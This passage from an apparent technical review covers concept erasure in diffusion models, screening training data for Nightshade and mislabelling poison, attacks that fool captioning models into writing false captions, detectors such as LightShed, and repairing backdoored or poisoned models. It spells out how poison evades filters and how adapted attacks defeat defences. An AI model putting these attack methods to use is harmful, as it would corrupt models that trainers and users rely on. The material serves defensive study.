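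*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports much greater damage. Its benchmark combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", with four images generated for each. On prompts outside the erased concept, accuracy fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with five other methods. It fell most on prompts close to the erased concept. CLIP and three models that answer questions about images gave similar scores, so a faulty classifier probably doesn't explain the drop.

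A loss of 25 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the other results for UCE. In Moon and colleagues' test, UCE slightly improved a score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions. The prompts used to measure the 25-point loss may explain part of the difference, because many of them share words such as "red" or "wooden". An edit aimed at "red car" can therefore affect pictures of many other red things. Erasing "blue couch", for example, also stopped the models from drawing a blue chair.

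The same study found that erasing an object makes a model more likely to give that object's attributes to another object. The prompts paired the erased object, described with an attribute, with a second object, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The original model wrongly gave the attribute to the second object in 35% of pictures. After the first object was erased, this rose to between 52% and 61%, and some birds came out wooden. A test that checks only whether the picture contains a bird would count a wooden bird as a success.

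None of these comparisons includes a random weight change as large as the edit, so part of the harm to distant concepts may come from the edit's size alone.

Erasing a concept can also lower the quality of pictures that still show the right subject. Amara and colleagues scored pictures with a model trained on human judgements of visible flaws, where a higher score means fewer flaws. After they erased "cat", the score for pictures of related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE scored slightly worse than the other two, although it preserved the identity of similar objects much better. Eleven people from the researchers' institution each compared 50 pairs of pictures and mostly preferred the quality of the original model's pictures.

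The pictures had both kinds of fault that matter for the conjecture. Some subjects were cropped or too small, which are faults of layout, and animals had misplaced body parts. Other pictures lacked sharpness or contained garbled text, which are faults of detail. Erasing one concept can therefore damage both the layout and the details of pictures of neighbouring concepts.

Most of this evidence comes from old models. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) puts twelve erasure methods into one framework, nearly all of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and notes that researchers still test such methods with different data, scores and settings. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a counterpart of ESD for flow-matching models, which applies the negative guidance to the predicted direction between image and noise. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not hold for flow-matching models.

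### Erasing many concepts

Model quality can collapse under mass erasure much as it does under mass poisoning. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists at once and then generated pictures from 30,000 ordinary photo captions. The last two columns repeat Shan and colleagues' results for poisoned Stable Diffusion XL:

| Concepts changed | CLIP score, erasure | FID, erasure | CLIP score, poisoning | FID, poisoning |
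|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 14.5 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.301 | 15.1 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 500 | 0.211 | 72.4 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.168 | 85.5 | not reported | not reported |

The models and test images differ, so only the trends are comparable. A hundred erasures hardly changed general image quality, while a hundred poisoning attacks nearly doubled FID. By 500 erasures or attacks, both models were failing on prompts in general. The erasure test used ordinary captions unrelated to the erased artists, so the damage had spread well beyond art.

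Gandikota and colleagues always protected the rest of a list of 1,000 artists, so they protected 900 when they erased 100, 500 when they erased 500, and none when they erased all 1,000. The table therefore cannot show how much of the collapse comes from erasing more artists and how much from protecting fewer. Protection does matter, because when they erased only ten artists and varied the number protected, protecting 500 or more almost eliminated changes in the styles of artists who were neither erased nor protected.

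The algebra may explain why the collapse comes late. Text vectors in the first Stable Diffusion models have 768 entries, so one matrix cannot in general satisfy 1,000 requests exactly. If the owner erases one artist, the old matrix already satisfies the other 999 requests, so there is little conflict. If the owner erases 500, changing the matrix to satisfy those requests also changes the outputs that the other 500 are meant to keep.

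Erasing concepts one after another is harder to assess. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD tended to damage the model more when they gave each successive concept its own 1,000 training steps, so they limited ESD to 1,000 steps in total, however many artists they erased. That limit protects the model but leaves only about ten steps per artist when 100 are erased.

Erasures may also fail when there are many edits. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the success of earlier methods dropped quickly as the number of edits rose, while its method, EMCID, kept working and did relatively little harm to other concepts.

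Erasing variants of a concept one at a time can remove it more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* found this when it removed 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", in both ways. The models still drew couches after simultaneous removal. The comparison covered only the target, so it doesn't show whether the extra edits did more harm elsewhere.

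The damage also depends on how the erased concepts are related, and erasing more of them does not always make it worse. Amara and colleagues scored related pictures for visible flaws, with higher scores being better. The score was 71.9 after they erased a single concept, 78.3 when they also erased its synonyms, and 71.4 when they erased it along with unrelated concepts.

Newer methods try to keep each edit from disturbing earlier ones. One method, included for comparison in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), uses 200 auxiliary prompts to limit how each erasure can change cross-attention. It remains unclear whether hundreds of successive fine-tuning runs would lead to the same collapse seen with UCE.

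### Ways to protect the rest of the model

The most direct protection is to list related concepts to preserve and penalise any change in them. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals, such as the tiger and the panther, to the preserve list one by one. Pictures of those animals improved, though some flaws remained, but the model gradually began to generate cats again. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house and a boat, did not prevent the flaws. Both results match the two-dimensional example.

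Benitez Pereira and colleagues got the protection without this cost. They used SPARE to replace "football field" with the moon, under three different preserve lists. The table gives changes in CLIP score, multiplied by 100, so a large negative number means a large loss:

| Scene | Usual list | Only sports scenes | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (erased) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
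| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

When the list included sports scenes, the courts survived almost intact and the football field disappeared more completely than with the usual list. Fine-tuning can adjust many layers together, so it may separate concepts that a single matrix cannot. But the test covered only one erased concept, with four pictures per scene, and the usual list also damaged the basketball court more than the football field itself.

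A set of retained prompts protects only concepts similar to those it contains. AdvUnlearn penalises changes on such a set, which in EraseBench consisted of ordinary photo captions. It still lowered accuracy on artists similar to the erased ones from 69% to 27%, a larger loss than ESD caused without a retained set. The comparison is not quite fair because AdvUnlearn also erased more thoroughly, but the photo captions clearly did not protect these artists.

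Adversarial preservation avoids having to guess which concepts to protect. During training, it searches for the concept that the current update harms most and adds a penalty for harming it. Searching for harm directly makes sense because similarity predicted the damage poorly in *I-CARE*.

Another option is to choose a replacement closer to the original concept. In the two-dimensional example with only (0, 1) preserved, the related concept's output moves by 0.8 times the distance between the erased concept's old and new outputs. Sending the erased concept to (0, 0) therefore moves the related one by 0.8, but sending it to (0.8, 0.6), roughly like replacing a cat with a tiger, moves the related one by only 0.51.

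Tests on real models partly support this idea. In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, Concept Ablation, which maps the erased concept to a chosen alternative, preserved twice as many related words as ESD, but the erased concept also survived about twice as often. When Amara and colleagues replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and an internet-famous cat with "Internet meme", the quality of related pictures did not consistently improve.

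A third approach changes only some of the denoising steps. ANT, a method from 2025, reverses guidance in the middle and late steps and is designed to leave the early ones unchanged, so that the model still composes its pictures normally. This relies on the coarse-to-fine order of denoising. It could plausibly work for properties that can still change in the middle steps, where Tinaz and colleagues could turn a teacup into a book without moving it. It should work less well for anything the model fixes in the earliest steps.

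Restricting erasure to the later denoising steps could also test the conjecture. If changes to the early steps cause most of the shared damage, this should harm fewer untargeted concepts than erasing at every step. Both erasures would have to remove the target equally well, because a weaker edit does less harm whichever steps it changes.

### How erasure differs from poisoning

A model's owner and an attacker may want the same change, such as making the model draw cats when asked for dogs, but they make it under different conditions. ESD gives the model one consistent target for the erased prompt, and UCE uses no images, whereas scraped poison pairs the same caption with conflicting pictures. An owner can also limit the edit to cross-attention and protect hundreds of other concepts by name, while training on poisoned data usually changes the whole denoising network.

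These advantages probably explain much of the difference at 100 concepts, where erasure left general quality almost unchanged and poisoning did not. Yet erasure harmed related concepts despite these advantages. If an edit confined to cross-attention and aimed at one breed of dog ruins several other breeds, an attack without those limits is likely to ruin them too.

After 500 erasures with UCE, the model failed on ordinary prompts even though there were no conflicting captions. Conflicting captions may still explain why poisoned models implode, but too many changes to the same cross-attention matrices can also break a model, unless something keeps those changes from interfering with each other. The training in the Hydra backdoor experiments did this for 500 altered associations.

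## How to screen training data for concept poison

A trainer can try to remove poison before training starts. Checks range from counting words in captions, which takes almost no compute, to redrawing every picture with another model. Some reliably find crude poison, but poison designed to evade a particular check usually gets past it.

### Counting concepts

Poisoning a concept usually means adding images with that concept in their captions, so a trainer can look for it by comparing how often each concept appears in new and earlier data. In a set of 100,000 images, about 100 are linked to "dog". That count would vary by about 10 (the square root of 100) by chance, so 300 extra dog captions would stand out. Poison would also stand out in a larger set, because the amount needed for an attack grows with the number of clean images of the concept.

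But a count only shows which concept to check, not which images are poisoned. Many alarms will also be false, because counts rise whenever a film or news event makes a subject popular. And since poisoning one concept also damages related ones, an attacker can harm "dog" by poisoning "puppy", without raising the count for "dog".

The check also fails when artists poison pictures they would have posted anyway. The poisoned images then replace clean ones instead of adding to them, so all 100 dog pictures could be poisoned without changing the count.

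### Comparing captions with images

An alignment filter discards the pairs whose image and caption match worst, usually as measured by CLIP score. Shan and colleagues tested such a filter at a 10% false-positive rate, meaning it discarded a tenth of the clean pairs. It caught 89% of dirty-label poison but only 47% of Nightshade's clean-label poison.

Removing 89% of mislabelled pairs is probably enough to stop plain mislabelling. An attacker needs 500 to 1,000 such pairs to corrupt a concept, and would have to add about 4,500 for 500 to survive the filter. Nightshade evades the filter better because its pixel changes hardly affect CLIP, so a poisoned photograph of a dog still scores as a good match for a dog caption.

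Suppose an attacker puts 300 Nightshade samples among 100,000 clean pairs. The filter flags

0.47 × 300 = 141 poisoned pairs

0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000 clean pairs

The filter's precision, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, is 141 / 10,141, or 1.4%. The trainer loses 10,000 good images, and 159 poisoned ones remain, more than the about 100 that a Nightshade attack requires. If the filter also discards a tenth of the 100 clean dog images, the poisoned share of all dog images falls only from 75% to 64%.

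Shan and colleagues report a much higher precision of 63% for the same filter. Precision depends on how common poison is in the data:

precision = 0.47 · p / (0.47 · p + 0.10 · (1 − p))

Here p is the poisoned share of all pairs. Solving for a precision of 0.63 gives a p of about 0.27, so about one in four pairs in the test must have been poisoned. In the example with 100,000 clean pairs, p is 0.003. The filter separates poisoned pairs from clean ones equally well in both cases, but when poison is this rare, nearly everything it flags is clean.

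Checking the flagged pairs by hand would not help much. One person could look through 10,141 pairs in about 14 hours at five seconds each, but the image in a Nightshade sample appears to match its caption, such as a dog with a caption about a dog.

### Loss and gradients

Poisoned pairs tend to have a high training loss, because a clean model has not learned to associate cat-like features with a dog caption. A trainer can use an existing clean model to measure the loss on each new pair, averaged over several timesteps, and drop the pairs with the highest loss. Shan and colleagues found that this method caught 47% of Nightshade poison at a 10% false-positive rate.

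Many harmless pairs also have a high loss, particularly those showing something the model has rarely seen. These are often the images that new training is meant to add, so discarding the tenth of the clean data with the highest loss may do more harm than discarding a tenth at random. The filter also needs a clean reference model. If an earlier update taught the model that "dog" means cats, more of the same poison will have a low loss.

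Using the alignment and loss filters together might help, though the second filter adds nothing if both miss the same samples. If their misses are independent, only 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%, of the poison would pass both. That would leave 84 of the 300 poison samples, fewer than the hundred an attack usually needs. But the filters would also remove up to 19% of the clean data, and an attacker could restore the attack by adding another hundred samples.

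A trainer could compute the gradient for each image-caption pair, which is the direction in which the pair would push the network's weights, and look for pairs whose gradients are unusual for their concept. Two pairs with the same loss can have very different gradients.

Nightshade samples are hard to find by looking for outlying gradients, because they all push the model in nearly the same direction. If a dataset has 300 poisoned and 100 clean dog images, the clean ones are the outliers. Looking for a separate cluster within each concept would be more sensible, but a clean concept can also have two clusters, as "jaguar" does because it means both an animal and a car. The gradients are also difficult to store. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has roughly 890 million weights, so at two bytes per weight, one gradient takes 1.8 gigabytes and 100,000 take about 180 terabytes. A trainer would have to compress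 them heavily or use only a few layers.

### Writing new captions

Recaptioning images with a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as input) works well against plain mislabelling. If a photograph of a chandelier has a caption about a bird, the model replaces the caption with one about a chandelier, and the poisoned pair becomes an ordinary training pair.

Recaptioning does little against Nightshade, because the altered images still look like the poisoned concept to the captioning model. An altered photograph of a dog gets a new caption about a dog, which recreates the poisoned pair. Shan and colleagues found that recaptioning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points.

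Recaptioning also gives attackers a new target, the captioning model. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image models and found training details for ten. Among those ten, every model from DALL-E 3 (2023) onward used captions written by a vision-language model. All of their developers except OpenAI and Google used public captioning models, which an attacker can download and study.

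The attack starts with an ordinary photograph of the destination concept, for example a statue. The attacker then looks for a small change δ to its pixels that makes the captioning model describe a cat:

minimise Dist(φ(x_statue + δ), φ(x_cat)), with |δ| below 16/255 at every pixel

The function φ is the part of the captioning model that turns an image into features. The limit keeps each pixel within 16 brightness levels of its original value, on a scale of 255, so people still see a statue. The trainer's own software then captions the image "cat", which produces dirty-label poison even though the attacker never supplied a caption.

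In tests on three public captioning models, the caption named the false subject and left out the real one for 71% to 73% of images from a web collection and 89% to 93% of images from a collection of detailed photographs. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned image models on 12,500 image-caption pairs, with 125 successfully mislabelled images for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for a poisoned concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to produce it in 95% of pictures, Stable Diffusion XL in 94% and FLUX in 99%. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed in 9%.

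The FLUX result shows that ordinary concept poisoning also works on a transformer model. The researchers scored only the poisoned concepts, so the result does not show how far the damage spreads. Poison also made up a quarter of the training pairs, far more than most attackers could achieve. With 25 samples per concept instead of 125, Stable Diffusion 2.1 still failed 58% of the time.

Two other attacks show how vulnerable captioning models are. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changed 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioning model divides an image, and the model produced the attacker's chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. The same change worked on different images. *Shadowcast* (2024) poisoned the vision-language model's own training data, using as few as 50 samples.

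### Defending the captioning model

An alignment filter catches these pairs at first because their images and captions don't match. Wu and colleagues tested four filters, each set to a 5% false-positive rate. The alignment filter removed all the poison, and the training-loss filter removed 45%. Filters for image quality and the quality of the caption's wording removed 6% and 1%, respectively.

A trainer can also degrade each image slightly before captioning it, to disrupt the pixel changes, and then pair the new caption with the original image. The next table shows how often the captions were wrong, and how often a model trained on the result failed on the poisoned concepts. In the adapted attack, the attacker knows about the defences and designs the pixel changes to survive JPEG compression and to fool the alignment filter:

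| Change before captioning | Wrong captions, basic attack | Wrong captions, adapted attack | Failed pictures, basic attack | Failed pictures, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

The alignment filter also caught just 6% of the poison from the adapted attack, down from 100% for the basic attack. These rates are somewhat pessimistic for the trainer because the tests used the four concept pairs on which the basic attack had worked best.

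An attacker does not always need to know which captioning model a trainer uses. Wu and colleagues designed pixel changes to fool eight public image encoders, and these changes also misled captioning models they had not been designed for. The changes worked on 81% of images for one public model but only 19% for another. Microsoft's and Google's commercial services miscaptioned 42% and 45% of images, respectively. After the researchers told both companies, Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

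The alignment filter caught only 13% of these images, although nobody had designed them to evade it. This is probably because the filter relies on CLIP, and all eight encoders were versions of CLIP. A trainer should therefore score alignment using a different kind of model, preferably one that is not public.

Using several captioning models gives only limited protection. Nvidia's image model SANA uses several to caption each image and picks one caption at random, favouring those with higher CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues copied this with three captioning models, using images the attacker had adapted to raise the false caption's score. When they always took the best-scoring caption, 99% of these images got the false one. With as much randomness as the method allows, 38% got it, and prompts for the poisoned concepts still failed 60% of the time.

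A trainer could treat disagreement between captions as a warning instead of choosing one of them. If an image gets a caption about a cat and its blurred copy gets one about a statue, the trainer can set the image aside. Blurring stopped more than half of the adapted images from getting the false caption, so this check might catch many of them. It is untested, and an attacker who knew about it would also design images to keep the false caption when blurred.

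Stronger cleaning works, but it degrades clean images. DiffPure adds noise to each image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. It reduced wrong captions from the adapted attack to 1.7%. But it also blurred the clean images so much that the average CLIP score of their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and over a quarter of the dataset dropped below 0.2, a common cut-off for discarding a pair.

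Cleaning 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, 500 million images would take over 6 million hours, roughly 40 times the computing time reported for training the first Stable Diffusion. A newer card would be faster, but probably not fast enough to make cleaning a whole web collection attractive.

### Detecting and removing the pixel changes

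The filters described so far look for the effects of poison on captions, loss or gradients. *LightShed*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, looks for the pixel changes themselves. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on clean images to make as many matched clean and poisoned pairs as a detector needs for training.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how the detector works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from the compressed version, learns to ignore what the image shows and to output only the added pattern, δ̂. The program then computes the entropy of this pattern:

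H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of pixels with value i. A blank pattern has an entropy of 0, and one with four equally common values has an entropy of 2. For a clean image, the network presumably outputs something close to blank. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the image, and it can then subtract the pattern:

x_clean = x − δ̂

The detector found 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. In the example with 300 poisoned samples, it would miss fewer than one on average. The base rate still matters, because a test with no false positives does not prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the test had included 10,000 clean images (an assumed number), the result would still be consistent with a true false-positive rate of 0.03%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag 30 of 100,000 clean images, and its precision would be about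 91%, still far above 1.4%.

The detector can do this because Glaze and Nightshade add patterns that follow the content of the picture, as Martin and colleagues found. In a Fourier transform, the added energy lies along the directions that already dominate the image, whereas random noise would spread it evenly. Inside a detection network, protected images still group by what they show, and each group has a smaller split between protected and unprotected images. Running both tools on one picture made it easier to detect.

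Some of this structure is probably unavoidable. Changes are hardest to see along existing edges and textures, so a tool designed to hide its changes will put them there. Martin and colleagues suggest that less regular patterns would be harder to detect. A detector trained on today's Nightshade may also miss a redesigned version until its owner retrains it, and it has no basis for detecting dirty-label poison, which contains no added pattern.

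Trainers may be able to clean protected pictures with an ordinary image-to-image model instead of a special tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested such models on six kinds of protection, including watermarks and the style cloak Mist, using prompts such as "Denoise the image". To test Mist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on cloaked Van Gogh paintings and used CLIP to classify the style of the pictures it produced. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three styles for 1.3% of the pictures when the paintings were left cloaked, 74.6% when FLUX had cleaned them first, and 48.2% when a purpose-built removal method had.

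The recovery looks less complete by a stricter measure, since Van Gogh was the top guess for only 4.1% of the pictures. The test also used just 19 paintings, and FLUX partly redrew them. The mean squared pixel difference from the original paintings was about four times as large after cleaning as with the cloak, so a trainer who cleans a whole dataset this way trains partly on FLUX's own pictures.

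Adding noise and removing it again destroys fine patterns first, for the same reason that diffusion models settle broad shapes before details. Changes hidden in broad patterns may therefore survive better. One such watermark did survive much better, with detection falling only from 100% to 88% after FLUX processed the images. But much of that watermark sat at the edges of the picture, and cropping away 0.7% of the image cut detection to 7%. For two of the schemes, Pleimling and colleagues also tried including the cleaning model in the process that designs the protection, but this mostly failed.

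They did not test Nightshade. There is some reason to expect similar results, because Nightshade's changes target one image encoder and have less effect on models that use another. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) treats this mismatch between models as the realistic case, since the person protecting a picture has to design against a particular model and the person removing the protection can use a different one.

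It is less clear how the two approaches to removal compare. Pleimling and colleagues showed people pairs of cat pictures, one from a model trained on clean images and the other from a model trained on Mist-cloaked images treated with *LightShed*. People preferred the picture from the model trained on clean images in over 85% of pairs, and the researchers concluded that the tool fails to remove Mist. But they found no significant preference when the other model was trained on untreated cloaked images. With 15 participants, the study may have been too small to detect one. It is also possible that Mist did little harm in this set-up and that the treatment added flaws of its own. The result concerns only Mist, so it does not contradict the detection rate for Nightshade.

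### Poison as protection for artists

Most people who use Nightshade want to keep their work out of training sets and don't see themselves as sabotaging anyone's product. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* traces the idea to a 2022 meeting where Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's makers, offered to help artists. Karla Ortiz, an artist who later sued several image-generation companies, said she would love a tool that made image generators produce bananas when someone put her name in a prompt.

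Artists have few other means of enforcement. They can join opt-out lists or post instructions on their websites telling scrapers to stay away, but a company can ignore both, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it did. In the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, Zhao describes Nightshade as a way to help enforce copyright. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the team as aiming "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until buying a licence becomes a reasonable alternative. The team denies wanting to break models.

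DailyAI reports that some critics compare the tool to a cyberattack. The spillover gives this objection some weight, because an artist who poisons "fantasy art" cannot limit the harm to that phrase or to companies that ignored an opt-out. The poison may also affect a university group that trains on the same scraped images, or a user who asks for a dragon.

Hanna Foerster, first author of *LightShed*, makes a different objection, that the protection may not work. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, she said that artists need to know they are still at risk and that she wants to help develop better tools. According to the LightShed website, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times, so many people may be relying on them. Her team shares its code only on request and only for research, but a company with machine-learning staff could probably rebuild the detector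 from the published description.

Shan and colleagues answer that if a trainer learns to recognise Nightshade images and leaves them out, the poison acts as a do-not-train mark and the artist gets what they wanted. This is a good argument against filters that discard images. With a detector as accurate as the one Foerster's team built, the trainer could also discard the poisoned images and lose almost no other data.

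The argument doesn't cover trainers who subtract the pattern or have FLUX redraw the picture, since they can then train on the artist's work. The mark then keeps out only trainers who choose to respect it, as an opt-out list does. Others still have to find and clean the images, but this gets easier as image-to-image models improve. Artists also can't update the protection on copies that someone has already downloaded, so future tools may remove it even if today's can't.

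## How to limit and repair damage after training

If a model turns out to be damaged, its owner can return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), train further on clean data, or try to erase the poisoned association. If the damage came from an add-on module, the owner can remove the module.

| Choice | What favours it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Removes all damage from later updates, even damage nobody has noticed | Loses everything else the model learned in those updates |
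| Train further on clean data | Keeps later learning and requires no knowledge of the poison | Takes a lot of data and may repair only part of the damage |
| Erase the association | Takes little time or data | Requires knowing the association, and can remove the concept or harm others |
| Remove an add-on module | Restores the base model exactly | Loses the style or subject the module added, and is hard once someone has merged it into other weights |

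### Further training on clean data

Poisoning can persist through later training on clean images. Shan and colleagues poisoned a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 samples for one concept, then trained it further on 200,000 randomly chosen clean images. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Concept sparsity makes a concept both easy to poison and slow to repair. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a random set of 200,000 contains only about 200 that show it, and these have to counteract 500 poisoned samples.

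Another result from Shan and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much clean data would be enough to repair a poisoned model. When they trained a model from scratch, attacks succeeded with poison equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. At that ratio, 500 poisoned images could overcome 25,000 related clean images. If related images make up 0.2% of the data, a random set would need 12.5 million images to include that many. This estimate is probably too high, because the ratio comes from training on clean and poisoned images mixed together, and clean images added afterwards may have more effect.

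An owner who knows which concept is affected could train the model on thousands of clean pictures of that concept instead of random pictures. This seems worth trying on a model with a single poisoned concept, because in hateful-meme experiments by Wu, Yu and colleagues, clean image-text pairs for one prompt repaired that prompt and some related ones.

Ding and colleagues tried to repair the imploded Stable Diffusion 1.5 model in which they had poisoned 500 concepts with 20,000 clean-label pairs. They trained it further on clean pairs only:

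| Further clean pairs | Accuracy, all concepts | Untargeted concepts | Poisoned concepts | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.660 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.712 | 41% |
| 20,000 | 0.715 | 0.734 | 0.696 | 45% |
| 30,000 | 0.733 | 0.718 | 0.748 | 50% |
| Benign model | 0.90 | 0.90 | | |

The first 10,000 pairs raised overall accuracy by 0.136, but the next 20,000 raised it by only 0.031. At that later rate, closing the remaining gap would take about 108,000 more pairs, compared with the 20,000 poisoned pairs that caused the damage. It would take even more if the returns kept diminishing.

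Ding and colleagues expected repair to take more data than the damage did, because a network with tangled links between words and images has more to relearn. Poisoned and untargeted concepts improved by about the same amount, which suggests that the first clean pairs mostly correct faults that many concepts share. The remaining faults may be specific to each concept, and a concept that appears in 0.1% of pairs has only about 30 pictures among 30,000 random pairs. This sparsity may explain why the gains shrink as more clean pairs are added.

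They conclude that it is probably more efficient to revert to the last benign version.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Reverting works only if the checkpoint is older than the poison. If the damage persists once it appears, an owner with dated checkpoints can find the first bad one by repeatedly testing the middle of the range that must contain it. With eight monthly updates, this takes three tests.

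The main drawback of replacing a model is the loss of any fine-tuning done on it. A company that has fine-tuned a public model on its own data may rely on that training to set its product apart. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues give this as the reason such companies would rather repair a model than replace it.

The owner can recover the lost training by repeating the update from the older checkpoint, but only after removing the poison from the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch is the gold standard when the owner knows exactly which data to remove, but fails when unidentified poison stays in the training set. Nightshade needs only about 100 poisoned samples, so a filter that finds 400 out of 500 may still leave enough for the attack to work again.

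### Tracing the poison with data attribution

Data attribution estimates which training images most influenced a generated picture. If a model draws cats for "dog", the owner could use attribution to trace those cats to the poisoned pairs and repeat the update without those pairs. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) lists detecting mislabelled or poisoned data among the uses of attribution.

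Current methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data may not be good enough for this. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write that a lack of reliability and robustness has kept attribution out of real-world use. They fine-tune a second copy of the model with a form of gradient ascent, which raises the loss, and then compare the two models using the same noise samples. Their method beat existing ones by a large margin on three datasets.

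The amount of computation is another obstacle. Many attribution methods compute gradients for every training image and every generated picture under study, at several timesteps. According to *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), this can take nearly as much computation as training the model. An owner who already suspects that the problem involves "dog" could examine only the pairs whose captions mention dogs or related animals. If 400 of 100,000 pairs qualify, the gradients for the training images take 0.4% as much computation.

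Some methods are also likely to identify the wrong training images. The nonparametric method compares small patches of a generated picture with patches of the training images. If a poisoned model draws a cat for "dog", the closest patches will probably come from ordinary cat photographs, because a Nightshade image still looks like a dog. Comparing latents instead of pixels might help, since Nightshade shifts the image's latent toward the destination concept, here a cat.

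After identifying every poisoned image, the owner still has to remove their effect from the model. Unlearning methods try to do this without full retraining, but most of the evidence on how well they work against poison comes from image classifiers. *MUBox* (2025) tested such methods with the poison already identified, and their success still varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method no longer preserved the classifier's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

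*Delta-Influence* (2024) combines tracing and unlearning using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given training example. Schoepf and Foster's method works from only part of the poisoned data. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for the method it builds on. These results come from classifiers, which only have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they may not carry over to image generators.

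### Erasing the association

Most experiments on erasure as a repair concern backdoors. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, planted two of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When a prompt contained the trigger, one backdoor added a patch to the corner of the picture and the other made the picture black and white. The researchers then compared ways to remove them, using 100 prompts that contained the trigger:

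| Method | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure (ESD) | 20% | 59% |
| Retraining on the original images, with the trigger in their captions | 97% | 81% |
| Self-distillation, attention to the trigger scattered | 100% | 85% |
| Self-distillation, attention to the trigger suppressed | 98% | 93% |

Running the erasure longer did not help. It removed the patch from 20% of pictures after 400 passes and 13% after 600, and it blurred the whole image.

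Self-distillation works better because it gives the model a correct training target. The backdoored model still generates normal images when the trigger is absent, so its predictions for a clean prompt become the target for the same prompt with the trigger. Training also matches the cross-attention maps for the two prompts. The owner has to know at least part of the trigger, but with a two-word trigger, knowing either word was enough to remove the patch in 95% to 99% of cases.

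Concept poisoning leaves no clean prompt for the poisoned concept that a repair method could learn from. Removing "dog" from "a photo of a dog" also removes the request for a dog, and bleed-through to related concepts has probably damaged the images generated for "puppy" as well.

A second, undamaged model can provide the target instead. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues start from one suspicious prompt and have a language model write 100 longer versions of it. A reference model draws pictures for these, and the damaged model trains on them briefly, only at the timesteps where the backdoor acts. They compared this with UCE and with REFACT, another method for editing concepts. FID (lower is better) here compares pictures for ordinary prompts with a clean model's pictures:

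| Method | Attack success, average of four backdoors | FID, average | Attack success, "beautiful dog" backdoor | FID, "beautiful dog" backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 85% | 42.9 | 47% | 36.3 |
| REFACT | 49% | 43.0 | 37% | 36.8 |
| UCE | 23% | 90.2 | 1% | 112.4 |
| Repair with a reference model | 2% | 42.4 | 4% | 44.4 |

The "beautiful dog" backdoor, which makes the model draw zebras, is the most similar of the four to concept poisoning. UCE mapped the phrase to an empty prompt, which stopped the model from drawing zebras but did not make it draw dogs again. The edit also made images for ordinary prompts much worse.

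The good result for the reference model has limited practical value here because both the reference and the damaged model were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the owner could simply have gone back to the reference. The method is more useful when the damaged model has later training worth keeping. Wang and colleagues also used version 1.4 to repair Stable Diffusion XL. After a Nightshade attack, an owner could try the same repair on the poisoned concept and its neighbours. If the model had imploded, the owner would have to repair nearly every concept.

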